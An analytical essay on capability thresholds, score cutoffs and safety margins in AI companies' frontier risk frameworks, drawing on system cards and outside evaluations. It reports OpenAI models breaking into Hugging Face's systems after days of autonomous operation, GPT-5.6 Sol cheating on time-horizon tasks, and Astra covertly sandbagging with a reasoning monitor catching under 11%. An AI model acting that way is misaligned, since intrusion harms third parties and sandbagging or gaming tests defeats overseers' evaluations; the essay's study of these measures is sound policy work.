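OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability and has two levels, High and Critical. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework doesn't give a number for "many."

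In a comparison of company thresholds, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's cyber threshold as "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. As a margin, Google DeepMind uses the safety buffers described earlier, which trigger a response before a model reaches the threshold.

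Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons. When a model reaches it, the developer "should make a strong argument" that the model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise to follow all such recommendations if its rivals don't.

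The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies to define their own risk tiers. Under the code, companies should include a "safety margin" for uncertainty in their assessments and proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether risks are acceptable.

None of these documents sets the size of a margin, though Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a buffer that left room for a sixfold scale-up of the model. A year later, in a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, so it had relied on rough predictions. It then dropped the number because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large a buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure of six,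 but it doesn't justify having no figure, since an uncertain measurement needs a larger margin.

Small differences in wording can also decide a verdict. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Critics argued that OpenAI then had to add safeguards against the model acting on its own. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, which the model hadn't shown. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after reportedly operating on their own for days. Fortune notes that this would seem to meet the condition. The two sides could disagree without misreading a score because the rule didn't specify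 a test of autonomy or a cutoff score for one.

### Score cutoffs in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has many numerical cutoffs for biology. The Critical level covers models that could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. OpenAI tests for this ability with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no training to refuse, the table gives the better of the two results.

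| Task | Cutoff | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra doesn't reach any of the four cutoffs. The score in the first task is a correlation between the model's predictions and the results for 1,100 virus shells. The correlation's standard error is about 0.02, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 0.072.

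The larger uncertainty is in the cutoffs themselves. OpenAI based the last three partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges setting them was difficult. Nobody has shown that a model at 0.60 is dangerous and one at 0.50 isn't. OpenAI also treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more ability.

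One of the tests that OpenAI is retiring shows how badly a cutoff can fail. The model, Astra, had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. OpenAI set the cutoff at 30% after surveying 20 experts. Some early versions of Astra inferred that there was a single right answer because a label in the test's software included the words "single_true". The final version scored 0.0%, although picking one protein at random would succeed 20% of the time. Neither result is likely to measure skill in protein design.

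Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a numerical test. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in part because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, training normally becomes nine times as effective each year, counting both computing power and better methods. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, making training 81 times as effective.

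A year with a gain of 60 times would be about 1.86 times the normal rate, just below the threshold. If that estimate were 26% too low, the true gain would be 81 times, enough to reach the threshold, and there is no agreed way to measure such gains that precisely. Someone would also have to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. In February, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and described the assessments this required as more subjective than it would like.

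### Cutoffs based on expert percentiles

For the High level in biology, OpenAI compares the model with human experts. Three of the four cutoffs are the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Each of these three is a rank within a fixed group of experts, expressed as a score, and some of the groups are very small.

Astra refuses to answer many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score even if it could have answered them correctly. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts refusals as correct.

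| Test | Questions | Experts | Cutoff | Astra | Counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

With 12 experts, the 80th percentile falls between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so it depends on two people's scores. Suppose the experts are a random sample from a larger population. The share of the sample who score below the population's true 80th percentile has a standard error of about 12 percentage points for 12 experts, 9 for 19 and 7 for 36. With 12 experts, a cutoff meant to mark the 80th percentile could easily mark the 68th or the 92nd, and there is a 7% chance that all 12 are below the true 80th percentile. The virology cutoff also involves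 some rounding, since 30.8% was the score at the 78th percentile.

This error matters little when the model is far above the cutoff. On the virology test, Astra is above it by about nine standard errors of its own score. OpenAI also reports that a pre-release version scored 57.8% when SecureBio, the research group behind these questions, tested it and left out refusals. The result is the same under all three ways of treating refusals.

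The lead is less secure on TroubleshootingBench. Astra's 48.4% is three standard errors above the cutoff if the 156 questions are independent. But the questions come in groups of three, with each group about one laboratory procedure. If the answers in each group were always all right or all wrong, the lead would be only about 1.7 standard errors, before allowing for the uncertainty from having only 12 experts.

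When refusals count as correct, ProtocolQA is the closest of the four to its cutoff. Astra scores 45.4%, with a one-sided upper bound of about 53.3%. The upper bound is 0.7 points below the cutoff, a gap of less than one question out of 108. The cutoff comes from only 19 people, so the result doesn't clearly show that Astra falls short of the 80th percentile of experts.

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra exceeds the cutoff depends on how refusals are scored. Astra got 38 questions right, which puts it well below the cutoff, but it refused or avoided 16 more, and counting those as right puts it well above. Counting refusals as right is the cautious choice for a danger threshold, because a user who gets past them may find the knowledge behind them, but it would be absurd for a quality threshold. The cutoff on this test is the score that the most common expert answer to each question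 would earn, not a percentile, and it is usually higher than a typical expert's score.

Astra scored above the cutoff on three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. The percentile is less well justified than the verdict, because the threshold is about whether a model can help novices, and a model could do that while scoring below most virologists. Beating most virologists on written questions also doesn't prove that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. OpenAI says further studies with real laboratory work might change its conclusion.

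### "Cannot rule out" and the cyber verdict on Astra

OpenAI reached its cybersecurity verdict on Astra without naming a cutoff. It first treated the model as possibly Critical, then decided that it was Critical.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's wording | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused work with Astra that lacked stricter security, and monitored every use of it as an agent |
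| 18 August | "may have" Critical ability | Required the strictest security for Astra, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 1 September | "now believe" it meets Critical | Announced tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | "reaches" Critical | Released Astra with the new safeguards |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the first announcement on a few days of internal tests and experts' views. A rule that applies when a company "cannot rule out" a danger resembles a cutoff on an upper confidence bound, since doubt leads to safeguards. But nobody calculated a bound, and the announcement gives no probability, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI put the chance that Astra was Critical at 5% or 50%.

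Acting on doubt took computing power and delayed projects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, and reports that a significant number of projects were still on hold. Some of this burden came from the Hugging Face incident, which had already led to tighter controls. But the extra controls on Astra started 25 days earlier than they would have if OpenAI had waited until it believed the model was Critical.

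OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. On one task, according to the system card, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two others that nobody had reported.

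The stronger evidence came from tests by experts. Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. These results match the threshold's wording much better than a percentage does, although most people wouldn't call two targets "many".

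An outside test pointed the same way. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The difference is nearly six standard errors, which leaves little doubt that Astra is the more capable model. It doesn't show that Astra is Critical, because no one had decided what score on that test would count as Critical.

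In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security research, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model has the same rating as Astra.

### METR's time horizons and a 16-hour gate

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how long a model can work alone, which testers can at least try to measure. OpenAI's MLE-bench is one possible source of evidence. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a general method in which testers give a model increasingly difficult tasks, plot its success rate, and find the difficulty at which it falls to a preset level, such as 10%. Irregular accepts that reducing a curve to one number loses information, but notes that decisions often need one.

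The research organisation METR does something similar, with difficulty measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If $h$ is that horizon and $t$ is the length of a task, a simple curve for the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours. The model then succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 144-hour tasks. A gate "at 16 hours" is therefore incomplete unless it names the success rate.

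METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model sometimes cheated on the tasks, and the result depends on how those attempts are scored. The table shows whether each figure meets a 16-hour cutoff.

| Model and figure | Hours | At a 16-hour danger threshold | At a 16-hour quality bar |
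|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, lower bound | 8.5 | no safeguards | fail |
| Mythos Preview, estimate | at least 16 | safeguards | pass |
| Mythos Preview, upper bound | 55 | safeguards | pass |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, strictest scoring | 11.3 | no safeguards | fail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, middle figure | 71 | safeguards | pass |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, most lenient scoring | over 270 | safeguards | pass |

Whether Mythos Preview needs safeguards at a danger threshold depends on who has the burden of proof. It does, by a wide margin, if Anthropic must show that the model is below the threshold, but not if someone else must show that it is above. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" does little to settle the question, because METR's tasks were too short to measure the model properly. Without longer tasks, the upper end of the interval isn't very reliable either.

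The upper bound for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower bound, while Sol's highest figure is more than 23 times its lowest. Sol's figures differ because of the scoring, so adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference.

Each of Sol's figures also has sampling error. With the strictest scoring, the upper bound would reach 16 hours if it were only 1.4 times the estimate, and Mythos Preview's upper bound is about 3.4 times its estimate. A threshold applied to the upper bound would therefore probably require safeguards for Sol under any scoring. With the middle figure of 71 hours, the lower bound would miss 16 hours only if it were less than 23% of the estimate. Mythos Preview's lower bound is 53% of its estimate, though intervals tend to widen when the tasks become too easy for a model.

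How to score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. A company that wants a model to do long jobs should count cheating as failure, because the job didn't get done. The choice is harder when the threshold is meant to detect danger. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do 70 hours of honest work, but finding forbidden shortcuts hardly makes the model safer.

### Rules that depend on competitors

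A company can also judge its model's risk against that of other companies' models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, in which a company argues that its model adds relatively little to the risks other AI systems already pose.

Anthropic's earlier policy set an absolute threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached the threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with commitments that depend on its competitors. The main one applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that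 the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. Under the old policy, reaching a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

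According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't raise the overall level of risk.

Near-ties weaken Anthropic's commitment because the policy doesn't say how large a significant lead is. Suppose the six systems A to F belong to six companies and 80% on the 500-question test is a danger threshold. A and B are both clearly above it, but A leads B by only 2.6 points, about 1.1 standard errors, so there is no clear evidence that A is ahead. A rule that only a clear leader must pause applies less often the closer the race is, and here it would require neither company to pause, although the test shows that both systems are dangerous.

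Anthropic has a second commitment that partly covers this case. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard, and delay until it does. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't show that. Anthropic also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

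Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could lead to a "collective weakening of standards over time". If each new model may add up to 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks modest, but the total risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and almost 11 times after 25. A fixed limit on total risk would stop this growth at some point.

The definition of uplift can cause the same drift. Amazon's cyber threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, counts only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Each time a company publicly releases a stronger model, the next model has to do more to reach the threshold. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which is based on what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote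 suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases don't change the baseline.

Anthropic's policy has other protections against drift. Its regular risk reports must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules separate the assessment of risk from the decision about how to respond, and they make slipping standards easier to see, but they don't require anyone to stop.

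### Fixed numbers or overall judgement

One argument for numerical thresholds is that they commit a company in advance. If the threshold is 80% and a model scores 82%, the company can't then decide that the test was a poor one. This matters most when the company making the judgement also pays for the safeguards.

Numerical thresholds also let outsiders check a verdict. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, while allowing for uncertainty, "so that we know when we are approaching them". The AI company Magic, for example, sets one cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown flaws. That cost would be hard to measure, but people would at least know what they were arguing about. A clear rule helps courts too. California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and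 colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Their assessment found most frameworks too vague for outsiders to check. It scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all of the group's best practices would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

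These scores are partly subjective, and they measure what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues would accept a measurable condition that isn't a number. For example, outsiders can check whether a model "took full control of a hardened operating system without human help", and that result is more informative than a score of 100% on a benchmark that may have been in the model's training data.

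*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A precise capability threshold achieves little if a developer can accept any safeguard as good enough once a model reaches it.

The first argument for overall judgement is that tests go out of date quickly. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests may miss new risks or give a warning too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. With Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber tests because they had become too easy and found that the public grading software for another was unreliable, so a rule tied to those tests would have needed rewriting just as the most dangerous model arrived.

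People can also use judgement to combine weak evidence. Suppose five independent tests each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. The majority verdict is wrong only about 6% of the time. If a single positive test were enough to trigger safeguards, almost every dangerous model would get them, but so would 67% of harmless ones. People who know the strengths of each test may do better than either rule.

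That benefit disappears if one fault affects all the tests. For instance, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The usual 95% interval around the lower score would be about 64% to 73%, far below the model's real ability. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning detected less than 11% of the sandbagging, compared with nearly all of it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

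OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly. Astra did this when instructed to, and the system card doesn't claim that it does so unprompted. Still, neither a cutoff nor a panel can correct for an error that nobody has noticed, though a panel can at least check whether the results make sense together and refuse to treat a low score as proof of safety.

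Judgement also has a weakness, because the people exercising it usually work for the developer. At Anthropic the chief executive and another company officer make the final decision on each risk report. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. GovAI describes an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, and this incentive is harder to resist when crossing it is a matter of opinion.

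Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Whatever evidence it uses, a safety case can state a cutoff, a margin and the result that would prove it wrong. If it omits these, outsiders will be no better able to check the verdict than they were with "cannot rule out".
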